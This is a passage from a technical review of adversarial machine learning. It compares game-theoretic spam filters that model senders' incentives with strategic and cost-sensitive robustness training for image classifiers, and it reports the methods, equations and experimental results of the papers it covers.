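The filter minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the logarithmic loss from the first section. The second, in which ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, discourages extreme weights that fit accidents in the training mail. The senders' loss increases with a message's score, because the filter is more likely to block messages that score higher. It also increases as they alter the message more, since an advertisement that is rewritten too heavily no longer promotes its product. The number ρ sets how much alterations add to the senders' loss.

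The true class y doesn't appear in the senders' cost. Spammers and honest senders both want their mail delivered, and the model treats them as a single player. The table gives the losses for messages with scores of 2 and −2, leaving out the other costs.

| Message | Filter's loss | Loss to a sender who wants delivery | Loss to a sender who wants errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, blocked | 0.13 | 2.13 | −0.13 |
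| Spam, delivered | 2.13 | 0.13 | −2.13 |
| Legitimate, blocked | 2.13 | 2.13 | −2.13 |
| Legitimate, delivered | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

Senders and the filter have opposing interests when the mail is spam, but identical losses when it is legitimate. The last column shows the worst-case version of the game, in which a sender's loss is always minus the filter's, so senders want even their own legitimate mail blocked.

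### The filter moves first

In the Stackelberg version, the filter chooses its weights by working backwards from the senders' best response:

1. Take any weights w the filter might choose.
2. Find the altered message x′ that minimizes the sender's cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − (g/ρ) w, where g = 1/(1 + e^(−s′)).
3. Put this x′ into the filter's cost, and look for the weights that make the result smallest.

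Step 2 means that senders shift each message in the direction opposite to the filter's weights, removing features that raise its spam score and adding features that lower it. The size of the shift depends on g, which is close to 1 for a message the filter would block and close to 0 for one that passes easily. Suppose ‖w‖²/ρ is 2. A spam message with a score of 3 drops to about 1.4, while a legitimate message with a score of −3 drops only to about −3.1, because its sender has almost nothing to gain from editing.

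The same thing happened when Brückner and Scheffer ran the model on real email. Although the modeled sender was not instructed to treat the two classes differently, with ρ at 4 it added or deleted an average of 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. With ρ at 16, the figures were 21.5 and 0.6. With ρ at 64, the sender changed about 16 words per spam message and none in legitimate mail.

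Step 3 is harder because it puts one optimization inside another. Such problems are intractable in general, and the solver that Brückner and Scheffer used may stop at weights that are best only among nearby ones. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) gives a method that finds the true optimum for a related game with squared errors, in which each sender pulls the prediction toward a target of its own. The 2011 derivation also lets the sender reach any list of numbers x′, even one that matches no possible email.

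### A wider margin for spam

If the sender's loss is the score s′ itself, then g is always 1, and every message's score drops by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ.

Suppose the filter is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that tries to keep the two classes well apart. Training penalizes spam that scores below 1 and legitimate mail that scores above −1. If every score is going to drop by κ, the filter should require spam to score at least 1 + κ before the drop, but it can accept legitimate mail that scores up to −(1 − κ). Brückner and Scheffer point out that this is an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. The game explains why the margins should differ, since spammers will reduce the margin on their messages while honest senders will increase it on theirs.

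The next table sets κ to 0.5. Its last row assumes a sender who can move scores just as far but wants errors.

| What the filter expects | Spam must score at least | Legitimate mail must score at most | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Senders who want delivery | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Senders who want errors | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

Preparing the filter for senders who want errors widens the gap by half, while preparing it for senders who want delivery only shifts the gap. With the wider gap, the filter needs larger weights or has to let more training messages fall short of it. If the real senders only want delivery, the extra separation on the legitimate side doesn't help.

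The narrower margin for legitimate mail is risky because it relies on honest senders to edit their messages. If κ were 1.5, training would allow legitimate messages to score as high as 0.5, and the filter would then block similar mail from anyone who didn't edit it. Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge that most honest senders don't write with filters in mind, though some newsletter publishers do. The logarithmic version of the sender's loss is safer in this respect because it predicts few changes to legitimate mail that already passes.

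### Users who want the right answer

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, extend the same idea to users with any preferred label. In their model a user wants label z, which is 1 or −1, and will change their details by a distance of up to 2 to get it. To classify a person with true label y correctly and with room to spare, the classifier needs

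y × s ≥ 1 − 2zy‖w‖

where s is the person's score before any change. Three kinds of user then lead to three different pairs of margins.

| What users want | z | Margin when y = 1 | Margin when y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label 1, such as a loan approval | 1 | 1 − 2‖w‖ | 1 + 2‖w‖ |
| The wrong label | −y | 1 + 2‖w‖ | 1 + 2‖w‖ |
| The correct label | y | 1 − 2‖w‖ | 1 − 2‖w‖ |

Email senders belong in the first row because they all want the label "legitimate". The last row describes users of a recommendation service, who want accurate predictions as much as the service does. Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned when some classifier does at least as well on the altered inputs as the best classifier does on unaltered ones. Such a service should explain its model to users, because users who understand it change their inputs in ways that improve its predictions.

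They tested this with ratings of coats by 290 shoppers, and simulated how shoppers would adjust their profiles after trying a few coats. Compared with standard training, accounting for these adjustments raised accuracy by up to 6.4% for one kind of simulated shopper and 3.8% for two others. The experiment didn't include a classifier trained for the worst case, so it shows the benefit of expecting helpful adjustments over expecting none. It also assumed that the service could learn during training what each user wanted. A bank or an email provider usually can't learn this by asking, since a fraudster won't answer honestly.

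### How the filters did on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of email, each sorted by date. One came from an email provider and covered 2007 to 2010. The others were mail from public mailing lists with spam added, the researchers' own mail, and a public test collection from 2007. From the oldest 4,000 messages in each collection, they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages for training, and repeated this 20 times. They divided the later mail into 20 successive periods and scored each filter on each period with the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks.

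Four collections with 20 periods each give 80 comparisons between any two filters. The table counts the statistically significant differences. "Delivery" is the Stackelberg filter with a logarithmic loss for the sender, and "sabotage" is the worst-case version of the same game. Invar-SVM is an older worst-case method, a support vector machine trained against the most damaging change in a chosen set.

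| Filters compared | First better | Second better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and sabotage | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Delivery and Invar-SVM | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| Delivery and ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Sabotage and ordinary logistic regression | 29 | 0 | 51 |
| Invar-SVM and sabotage | 39 | 10 | 31 |

The filter trained on the assumption that senders want their messages delivered did best overall, as one would expect from the argument against worst-case training. But the filter trained against sabotage also beat ordinary logistic regression, which assumes no attacker, 29 times and never clearly lost to it. Training against the wrong attacker was therefore still better than ignoring attackers altogether.

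The 48 to 9 result is weaker evidence about the effect of the sender's goal than it looks. Invar-SVM is also trained for the worst case, yet it beat the sabotage filter by almost as much as the delivery filter did. The two worst-case filters differ in the changes they allow and in how the training works, so those details can matter about as much as the sender's goal. The mathematical shortcut for the delivery filter doesn't apply to the sabotage filter, so some of the difference may come from the sabotage filter's harder optimization. The counts don't show how large the differences were. On the provider's mail, the advantage of the game-based filters over ordinary ones shrank as the training set grew.

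In the 2012 experiments, Invar-SVM was trained against spammers who delete up to 25 words per message, and it left legitimate mail unchanged. It therefore wasted no protection on sabotage by honest senders, but one of the new filters still beat it 57 times to 5 and the other 57 times to 3. It even lost to an ordinary support vector machine, 30 times to 20, whereas the 2011 version, which rescaled features instead of deleting them, had beaten one 64 times to 2. The 2012 version's training assumed the worst about spammers' goals, but it probably lost because it made no allowance for them adding innocent words. In the rival model, spammers added about 22 words to each message from the email provider's collection.

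### Real drift and simulated replies

The spammers who sent the later emails, in 2009, were trying to get past the filters then in use and had never seen the experimental ones. Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, such as new products and new mailing lists. In the 2007 collection, which covers only a few months, most of the methods did about equally well, presumably because the mail had barely changed.

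An email provider wants a filter that works on next year's mail, so the experiment is useful whatever caused the drift. But measuring how much conservatism hurts a filter's performance would require spammers to see each filter and adapt to it, which didn't happen in this experiment.

Brückner and colleagues did simulate such replies in 2012, though only for two kinds of filter. One was an ordinary filter, and the other was a filter trained for the Nash equilibrium. They tested each on unaltered mail and on mail altered by a sender playing the equilibrium. These are the F-measures for the logistic regression versions:

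| Collection | Unaltered mail: ordinary | Unaltered mail: Nash | Altered mail: ordinary | Altered mail: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Public test collection | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Even a filter designed for self-interested senders does worse when they don't alter their messages. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter scores 0.033 lower when nobody alters anything and 0.013 higher when the senders do. It has the higher expected score only if the chance of facing senders who alter their messages is above about 72%, or about 14% on the mailing lists. The test didn't include a worst-case filter, so it doesn't show how well one would have done against the same senders.

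The defender also has to know how much senders are willing to change. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ by training on the oldest 2,000 messages and checking the results on the next 2,000. Changing ρ made almost no difference to the scores on those newer messages, although the choice of parameters had a much stronger effect on later mail. They concluded that ρ is difficult to estimate without labeled mail from the future or some other knowledge of the senders, and they fixed its value for the remaining experiments. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument against worst-case training. A defender can easily guess that spammers want their mail delivered, but their best response also depends on what they will give up for that, and the newest available mail provided little evidence of it.

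### Why a Nash filter needs stronger assumptions

A Stackelberg filter depends on a correct description of the senders' costs. It also assumes that senders can see the filter, which is usually too pessimistic because email providers don't publish the details of their defenses.

A Nash filter is suitable only if senders know what the filter is trained to minimize but can't see the filter itself, and if the game has only one equilibrium. If there are two, the filter may be trained for one while the senders play the other, and either side can then do arbitrarily badly.

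Even proving that the equilibrium is unique was difficult. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof that Brückner and Scheffer had published in 2009, and the 2012 paper replaced it with a new theorem. For Nash logistic regression with equally weighted messages, a single equilibrium is guaranteed if r × ρ is at least 1. When the penalty for altering messages is small, the filter must penalize large weights more heavily to meet this condition. In trials where r × ρ fell short of 1 by a factor of up to four, the program still reached the same answer from every starting point. At factors of 8 and 16, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

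The order of moves made little difference on real mail. The Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 of the 80 comparisons and lost in 14. This is to be expected if the senders were ignoring both filters, since the advantage of moving first comes from the senders' response.

### Pessimistic bilevel filters

More recent work keeps the Stackelberg order but gives more attention to ties between the sender's best replies. A pessimistic bilevel model assumes that the sender puts its own goal first and, when several replies serve that goal equally well, chooses the one that hurts the filter most. The 2011 game has the same rule, but it never applies there because the penalty for altering a message leaves the sender with only one best reply.

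In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) removed that drawback. In their model, the sender writes new spam by choosing how often each word appears, and many choices can be equally good. They trained on the 2,000 oldest messages in a public collection and tested on later years, and did the same with fake and genuine Amazon reviews. On email up to 2001, their filter was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression, but it did better in later years. It also beat the 2011 Stackelberg filter in every year from 2003 on with at least one of the seven amounts of invented spam they tried, though a real defender would have to choose the amount in advance. Amounts equal to 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training set worked best, and 25% gave the worst results in almost every year.

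Because this sender produces only spam, it is not much milder than a sender that maximizes the filter's loss. The filter's task is easier mainly because honest senders no longer attack it.

A modeled sender who isn't penalized for altering a message also has no reason to keep it readable. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, illustrate this with a short phishing email that told its reader an account had been compromised and gave a link to recover it. Rewording it to say that the account was in danger got it past a simple filter. A string of random letters did even better by the modeled sender's measure, with a loss of 0.443 compared with 0.869 for the rewording, though no real spammer would send it. They therefore required the vector representing each altered message to stay close in direction to the original's, on a scale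 where 1 means the same direction. The reworded email scored 0.992 and the random letters 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 rules out only the random letters.

With this limit, the filter beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year, on both emails and reviews. It improved only a little on the version without the limit, but its results depended much less on where the training started. The loosest limit tested, 0.9, gave the worst typical results. These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they show results from the best settings for each test year.

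The same pattern appears when the model predicts a number. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho) considers home sellers who lie about the distance to a station to get a higher valuation. Such a seller wants the estimate to be wrong in one direction, and the lie has to be believable. In tests with simulated cheats, the error was lowest when the modeled attacker controlled two training examples for house prices and one for wine ratings. As the attacker's share grew, the error rose until it roughly matched that of ordinary regression.

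These models are becoming easier to train. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single–level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, argue that assuming senders break ties against the filter need not make the problem harder to solve than assuming they break ties in its favor. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies a faster method to four public email collections, the largest with 75,419 messages. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same four collections to study filters trained on one and tested on another. This is a harder test of whether a filter has learned something general about spam, but the senders in the second collection haven't seen the filter.

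## Attackers who want particular errors from an image classifier

Unlike a spam filter, an image classifier with ten labels can get a photograph wrong in nine ways, and an attacker may want only one of them. Ehrenberg and colleagues developed strategic training for defenders who have some idea which errors attackers want, and compared it with worst-case training on photographs and road signs. Cost-sensitive robustness, an older line of research, also protects against some errors more than others, but according to how much each error hurts the defender.

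### Training against a set of possible goals

Strategic training starts from the attacker's utility u, a matrix with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the model might give.

Defenders rarely know this matrix exactly. They can instead collect the plausible matrices in a set U and prepare for whichever does the most damage:

min over f of ( max over u in U of E[ loss(y, f(x + δ_u)) ] )

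As before, δ_u is the allowed change that maximizes u(y, f(x + δ)). Each attacker in this formula acts for its own benefit, and the defender assumes the worst only about which attacker will turn up. Suppose the defender believes that vandals want stop signs read either as "yield" or as a speed limit. The defender calculates the model's error rate against each kind of vandal and trains the model to reduce the higher of the two rates.

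If U contains every possible matrix, the result is worst-case training. For a defender who simply counts errors, the proof is short:

1. Whatever the attacker's utility, δ_u is one of the changes in Δ. It can't cause an error on a picture that no change in Δ can spoil, so the error rate against any u is at most the worst-case error rate.
2. The full set includes the matrix of the loss-maximizing attacker, who causes an error whenever an allowed change can do so. The maximum over U therefore reaches the worst-case error rate.

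Removing matrices from U can lower the maximum but never raise it. The defender still has an upper bound on the error rate, but only for attackers whose utilities remain in U.

Checking every matrix in U may be impractical. With ten classes and one target for each, there are 9¹⁰ possible matrices, or about 3.5 billion. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore use a dominating utility, a single matrix that can stand for a whole family. When all the payoffs are 0 or 1, one way to build it is to write a 1 wherever any attacker in the family has a 1. For the two kinds of vandal, this gives an attacker who is happy with either "yield" or a speed limit. That attacker succeeds on every picture where at least one of the vandals could, so a model that holds up against the combined attacker also holds up against both vandals. (This assumes that a vandal who can't get the wanted label leaves the sign alone.)

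The shortcut is exact if the combined attacker is a member of U, and too pessimistic otherwise. Suppose small changes can make the classifier read half of the stop signs only as "yield" and the other half only as a speed limit. A vandal who wants just one of these errors succeeds on half of the signs, but the combined attacker succeeds on all of them.

The shortcut doesn't help a defender who knows only that the attacker has one target per class, because the combined matrix would have a 1 for every possible error, which is the same as worst-case training. This defender can still do better by trying the nine possible targets for each class separately and keeping the most damaging one. This works because the average error is a sum over classes, and it takes 90 targeted attacks instead of 3.5 billion.

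### Near targets and distant targets

Most of the results come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs with six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested three types of attacker on it. A k-hot attacker, named for the k ones in each row of its matrix, wants any of k chosen labels for each class. A semantic attacker wants the model to confuse things of the same general kind, while an anti-semantic attacker wants it to confuse things of different kinds.

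| Attacker | Example with photographs | Example with road signs |
|---|---|---|
| k-hot, with k = 1 | Cat labeled "frog", and one target for each other class | Stop sign labeled "yield", and one target for each other sign |
| Semantic | Cat labeled "dog" | Speed limit 30 labeled "speed limit 80" |
| Anti-semantic | Cat labeled "truck" | Speed limit 30 labeled "stop" |

The next table shows how a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, did against these attackers after worst-case training. The second column shows how many of the 90 possible confusions each attacker wants, where the two groups are animals and vehicles. Slack is the difference between each row's accuracy and the 45.5% in the first row.

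| Attacker | Confusions wanted | Attacked accuracy | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-maximizing | 90 | 45.5% | 0 |
| Semantic | 42 | 49.6% | 4.1 points |
| Three targets per class, on average | 30 | 58.5% | 13.0 points |
| Anti-semantic | 48 | 67.4% | 21.9 points |
| One target per class, on average | 10 | 69.9% | 24.4 points |

Which errors an attacker wants matters more than how many. The anti-semantic attacker wants slightly more confusions than the semantic one but causes far fewer errors, because a small change to an image rarely makes the network classify a cat as a truck. The semantic attacker wants fewer than half of all possible confusions, yet does almost as much harm as the loss-maximizing attacker, because most of the errors that are easy to cause are among those it wants.

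The averages for attackers with one or three targets probably hide large differences. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) tested each pair of true digit and target digit separately, using a network trained to resist every error on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. They couldn't rule out a successful attack for 10% of the nines when the target was 4, but the figure was only 0.26% for ones when the target was 9. A defender who expects a one-target attacker but doesn't know the target should care more about the worst of these figures than the average.

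To see how much worst-case training had reduced accuracy, Ehrenberg and colleagues trained the same kind of network against the attacker it would actually face. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 73.4% against anti-semantic attackers and from 49.6% to 52.5% against semantic attackers, eliminating about 18% and 6% of the errors, respectively. Worst-case training had therefore reduced accuracy by at least 6.0 percentage points in the first case and 2.9 in the second, since some other model might do better still.

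Strategic training reached 73.4% against anti-semantic attackers, 28 points above the guarantee of 45.5%. About 22 of those points were therefore slack in the guarantee, and only 6 came from retraining.

### When the attack fails but the model is still wrong

Every wrong label lowers the defender's accuracy, including labels that the attacker didn't want. If an attacker tries to get a picture of a cat labeled "truck" and the model labels it "dog", the attack has failed, but the defender still has an error.

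When Ehrenberg and colleagues attacked the worst-case-trained model on behalf of attackers with one target label per class, only 54.2% of the model's errors were the target label. If that share applies to the average error rate of 30.1%, these attackers succeeded on about 16% of pictures. On another 14% or so, the model gave some other wrong label. It would have misclassified some of those pictures without any attack, and on others the attempt to produce one label presumably produced a different one.

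Whether this is the right way to count errors depends on the defender. A photo-sorting service wants every label to be correct, so it should count every error. A bank that reads checks may care much less about a failed forgery that produces a nonsensical amount, because a clerk will look at it. The same model is therefore safer for the bank than its attacked accuracy suggests.

The estimate of slack also depends on what attackers do when they can't succeed, as when no allowed change could make the classifier read the stop sign as "yield". If they send an altered picture anyway, they add errors that nobody wanted, which makes the slack look smaller.

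### How far to trust the measurements

All of these numbers depend on a search that can miss damaging changes, partly because such searches usually maximize a smooth loss instead of the error rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that even the change with the highest loss may leave the model's answer correct.

In an invented example with ten labels, one altered picture of a cat makes the model give "cat" a probability of 11% and each of the other labels just under 10%. The logarithmic loss is about 2.2, but "cat" is still the most likely label, so the model is right. Another altered picture gives "cat" 49% and "dog" 51%. The loss is only about 0.7, but the model is wrong. A search for the highest loss would choose the first picture, and the attack would be counted as a failure. Attacks that maximize the loss therefore tend to make models look more robust than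 they are.

If a better search lowered the 45.5% and left the other scores unchanged, the slack would be larger than the table shows. The measured loss from conservatism is a lower bound only if the search is equally good against both models. If the search missed more errors in the strategically trained network than in the worst-case-trained one, part of the 6-point advantage isn't real.

The training is also imperfect. Ehrenberg and colleagues report that the worst-case-trained ResNet18 has an accuracy of 45.5% against the loss-maximizing attacker in one set of results and 48.0% in another. The 2.5-point difference between these two versions of the same measurement is nearly as large as the 2.9 points that strategic training gained against semantic attackers. The 6-point gain against anti-semantic attackers is easier to distinguish from such variation.

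On road signs, some of the improvement came from an unrelated difference in batch size, the number of images a program processes before each adjustment to the network. When Ehrenberg and colleagues made the batch sizes equal, the scores of the strategically trained networks dropped to 57.0% against semantic attackers and 78.4% against anti-semantic ones. These scores are fairer for judging how much the attacker's goal matters. The gap between the two attackers is about 21 points, almost the same as on CIFAR-10, so the advantage of facing an attacker with distant targets doesn't seem to be limited to images of animals and vehicles.

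### Why guarding every label can weaken some of them

Worst-case training searches for whichever error is easiest to cause. For a picture of a cat, that usually means mistaking it for a similar animal, such as a dog. To tell cats from dogs in pictures altered this way, the network learns to ignore fine details that a small change can fake. Some of those details, such as fur texture, may be useful for classifying ordinary pictures.

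An anti-semantic attacker has no reason to fake details like fur, which help tell cats from dogs. A network trained against this attacker can keep using those details and needs to be careful only about features that separate animals from vehicles. A semantic attacker does fake the fur, so the network has to give up most of the details it would lose in worst-case training. This would explain why strategic training helped twice as much against anti-semantic attackers as against semantic ones.

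Other experiments support part of this explanation. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) tested targeted attacks on every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, also with a ResNet18. On a network trained to resist attacks, the success rate fell almost to zero for some attempts to get a vehicle classified as an animal. Attacks were much easier when the original and target classes were both vehicles or both animals.

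If attacks across the two groups rarely succeed, many of the errors under anti-semantic attack are probably confusions between two animals or two vehicles, which this attacker didn't want. The 6-point improvement may then come largely from fewer ordinary mistakes. Those mistakes matter to the defender, but they lower attacked accuracy just as successful attacks do. The next section covers the clean accuracy of the same networks, which helps to separate the two.

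A defender can't tell how well a model resists distant targets from where its errors usually fall. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows this on CIFAR-100, a similar collection whose 100 classes are sorted into broader groups. Under untargeted attack, a network with ordinary training rarely confused one group with another, because the attack stopped at the nearest wrong label. But an attack that aimed at a class in another group could reach one for nearly every picture. Worst-case training improved protection between groups as well as within them, even though it didn't specifically aim to. The targeted attack still did severe damage.

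### Proving that the costly errors can't happen

Counting only the errors attackers want helps show whether protecting unwanted labels weakens the protection of wanted ones. Zhang and Evans did this, though they chose which errors to count by how much they would harm the defender. They also avoided the problem of weak attacks by using proofs instead of searches.

Their method starts from a cost matrix C. The entry C(y, t) is the cost when an attacker takes a picture of class y and makes the model label it t. For each picture and each costly label t, a program then does the following:

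1. It considers every change that moves no pixel by more than a limit ε, and works out a region that contains all the scores the network could give. The exact region is too complicated to calculate, so the program uses a larger and simpler one.
2. It calculates a number J(t) that is no greater than the smallest possible lead of the correct label over t anywhere in that region.
3. If J(t) is at least zero, no allowed change can make the network prefer t.

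A picture is certified when J(t) is at least zero for every label t that carries a cost. It can pass even if an attacker could easily change its predicted label to one with zero cost. The robust error is the share of relevant pictures that aren't certified. Because the simplified region is too large, this share may include pictures in which no attack could cause a costly error, and so overstate the error. A search for attacks may understate it by missing some that would work.

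Training minimizes

average of loss(y, f(x)) + α × penalty

where α sets how much protection counts relative to accuracy on unaltered pictures. The penalty for each picture is

log( 1 + Σ C(y, t) e^(−J(t)) )

with the sum taken over the costly labels. The program averages this penalty within each class and then adds up the classes. Suppose that only one label is costly, at a cost of 1. If the correct label has a guaranteed lead of 2 over it, the penalty is about 0.13. If J is −2, the penalty is about 2.13. Raising the cost to 10 raises the first penalty to about 0.86, so the network has a reason to increase the lead further. A label with zero cost adds nothing.

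Zhang and Evans compared networks trained this way with a network trained to resist every error. The table gives the robust error only for the costly confusions. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on MNIST and up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Errors that matter | Number of confusions | Trained against all errors | Trained against these errors |
|---|---|---|---|
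| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: the ten most vulnerable confusions | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| MNIST: any even digit misread | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: frog read as bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog read as anything else | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: animal read as vehicle | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% |
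| CIFAR-10: vehicle read as animal | 24 | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The network trained to resist every confusion was less robust in all nine cases, often by a wide margin. When the defender cared only about fours being read as nines, that network's robust error was about 9 percentage points higher. Zhang and Evans argue that general robustness training uses "a large fraction of the capacity of the network on unimportant transformations." The results fit that explanation, since training against only the important confusions helped less as more confusions became important. It cut robust error by about 90% when the only important confusion was 4 read as 9, but by 28% when half of all confusions were important.

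The last two rows of the table together cover the errors an anti-semantic attacker wants. Training that concentrated on animals misclassified as vehicles cut the robust error by more than half, and training that concentrated on the reverse cut it by a third. These results are more direct evidence than accuracy under attack that specialized training can strengthen protection against errors between groups, although the networks were smaller than a ResNet18.

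One difference between the two training methods complicates the comparison. The cost-sensitive objective has a separate term for unaltered pictures, and Zhang and Evans tuned its weight for each task. The general method has no such term. On CIFAR-10, the cost-sensitive networks also made fewer errors on unaltered pictures in every task, with error rates of 24.8% to 31.6% compared with 31.8% for the general method. The extra flexibility may account for part of the improvement in both kinds of error.

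Costs can take values other than 0 and 1. In one experiment, Zhang and Evans imagined a check forger who changes small digits to larger ones, and set the cost to the square of the difference. Reading a 1 as a 9 then has a cost of 64, while reading a 9 as a 1 has a cost of 0. Their training reduced the average "robust cost" from 2.245 to 0.947.

That average adds up the costs of every label the program couldn't rule out, so it isn't an expected loss. A zero that an attacker might turn into any other digit would contribute 1 + 4 + 9 and so on up to 81, a total of 285. But the network gives only one answer per image, so the attacker could never cause a cost of more than 81 with that digit. The measure is useful for comparing two networks, but it overstates the harm an attack could do.

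### Larger networks and a medical example

Zhang and Evans's method works only for small networks and small changes. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to larger ones in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and picks the most common label as the final answer. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture can't alter the answer.

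The certified radius is the size of the change that the answer is guaranteed to survive. For a correctly labeled picture it is

r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ]

where σ is the amount of noise, p is the share of copies with the correct label, and q is the share with the most common wrong label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. To get the cost-sensitive radius, Xin and colleagues let q be the share of the most common costly label instead.

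In an invented example, σ is 0.5 and 70% of a picture's noisy copies get the correct label. A harmless wrong label gets 25%, the only costly label gets 2%, and other harmless labels share the rest. The ordinary radius is about 0.30, while the cost-sensitive radius is about 0.64. If attackers can make changes of size 0.5, the ordinary calculation can't certify the picture, but the cost-sensitive one guarantees that no attacker can produce the costly label. The classifier is the same in both cases. The ordinary radius is smaller because it covers every wrong label, including those the defender considers harmless.

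Xin and colleagues then trained classifiers to increase the cost-sensitive radius. The next table gives the percentage of relevant CIFAR-10 pictures with a certified radius above 0.5. Its middle column shows the best of four existing methods that treat all errors alike.

| Errors that matter | Best method for all errors | Trained against these errors |
|---|---|---|
| One class read as anything else | 27.3% | 54.8% |
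| Several classes read as anything else | 30.2% | 46.8% |
| One class read as any of several chosen labels | 45.2% | 80.4% |
| One class read as one chosen label | 58.0% | 92.4% |

The extra protection didn't reduce overall accuracy on ordinary pictures, which was 67.3% to 67.5% with the new training and 65.4% to 66.9% with the existing methods. Much of the protection didn't depend on the details of the new method. When Xin and colleagues gave more weight to the sensitive class in one of the existing methods, its score for a single chosen label rose from 57.1% to 80.4%. On Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, the gains were smaller, partly because the existing methods already did well. The best score for a single chosen label rose from 90.2% to 94.7%.

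In a direct comparison on a single costly error, the new method and Zhang and Evans's method certified almost the same share of pictures, 93.5% and 92.4%, but the new method had an overall accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 61.2% for the old one.

In their medical test, Xin and colleagues trained a classifier to label photographs of skin lesions benign or malignant. With only two labels, each picture has one possible error, so the penalties determine which pictures the training protects most. Missing a malignant lesion was penalized ten times as heavily as raising a false alarm. This training increased the share of sensitive pictures with a certificate to 34.4%, from 21.1% for the best general method. The classifier also recognized 41.3% of the malignant lesions, compared with 25.0%, but it still missed too many for any clinic to accept.

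### The attacker's matrix and the defender's matrix

A matrix of the deployer's losses and a matrix of the attacker's gains both have a row for each correct label and a column for each answer, and papers on cost-sensitive robustness don't always distinguish them. Zhang and Evans define the cost as potential harm to whoever deploys the model, but they also justify ignoring some errors by saying they have no value to an attacker. Xin and colleagues interpret a zero in the cost matrix to mean that attackers have little incentive to cause that error. The distinction hardly matters in check forgery, because the forger gains roughly what the bank loses.

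In other cases, how bad an error is for the defender doesn't indicate whether an attacker would want it. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) rates the danger of confusing road signs. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 gets the highest rating, because the car may drive much too fast, while reading a pedestrian crossing as a school crossing is harmless. These ratings would be the same if nobody ever tampered with a sign. A resident who is angry about speeding might want cars to read the 80 sign as 30, the reverse of the most dangerous error.

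The skin-lesion costs can show what happens when a defender confuses the two matrices. Suppose a health insurer uses a classifier to check claims, and a dishonest clinic alters pictures of harmless moles so that it can bill for removing them. The insurer still considers a missed cancer ten times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but the clinic only wants false alarms. The insurer has a choice between two classifiers with invented error rates:

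| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered malignant lesion labeled benign | 5% | 20% |
| Altered benign lesion labeled malignant | 20% | 5% |
| Error rate on unaltered pictures of either kind | 2% | 2% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are malignant and 900 are benign. The next table gives the insurer's total cost, counting 10 for each missed cancer and 1 for each false alarm.

| Who alters the pictures | Classifier A | Classifier B |
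|---|---|---|
| An attacker who maximizes the insurer's cost | 230 | 245 |
| A clinic that wants false alarms | 200 | 65 |
| A saboteur who wants cancers missed | 68 | 218 |

Cost-sensitive robustness would select classifier A, because it assumes that an attacker will cause whichever errors cost the insurer most. When the attacker is the clinic, this choice costs the insurer 135 more than necessary. The cost matrix accurately reflects what the insurer wants to avoid, but it directs most of the protection to malignant lesions, which the clinic does not attack.

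Training should use both matrices, each in its own place. The attacker's utility determines how the attacker will change the picture, and the defender's cost determines how bad the result is:

min over f of E[ C(y, f(x + δ_u)) ], where δ_u maximizes u(y, f(x + δ))

The methods in this section differ in what they put in those two places.

| Method | What the attacker maximizes | What the defender minimizes |
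|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | Errors of any kind | Errors of any kind |
| Cost-sensitive robustness | The defender's cost | The defender's cost |
| Strategic training | The attacker's utility | Errors of any kind |
| Both matrices | The attacker's utility | The defender's cost |

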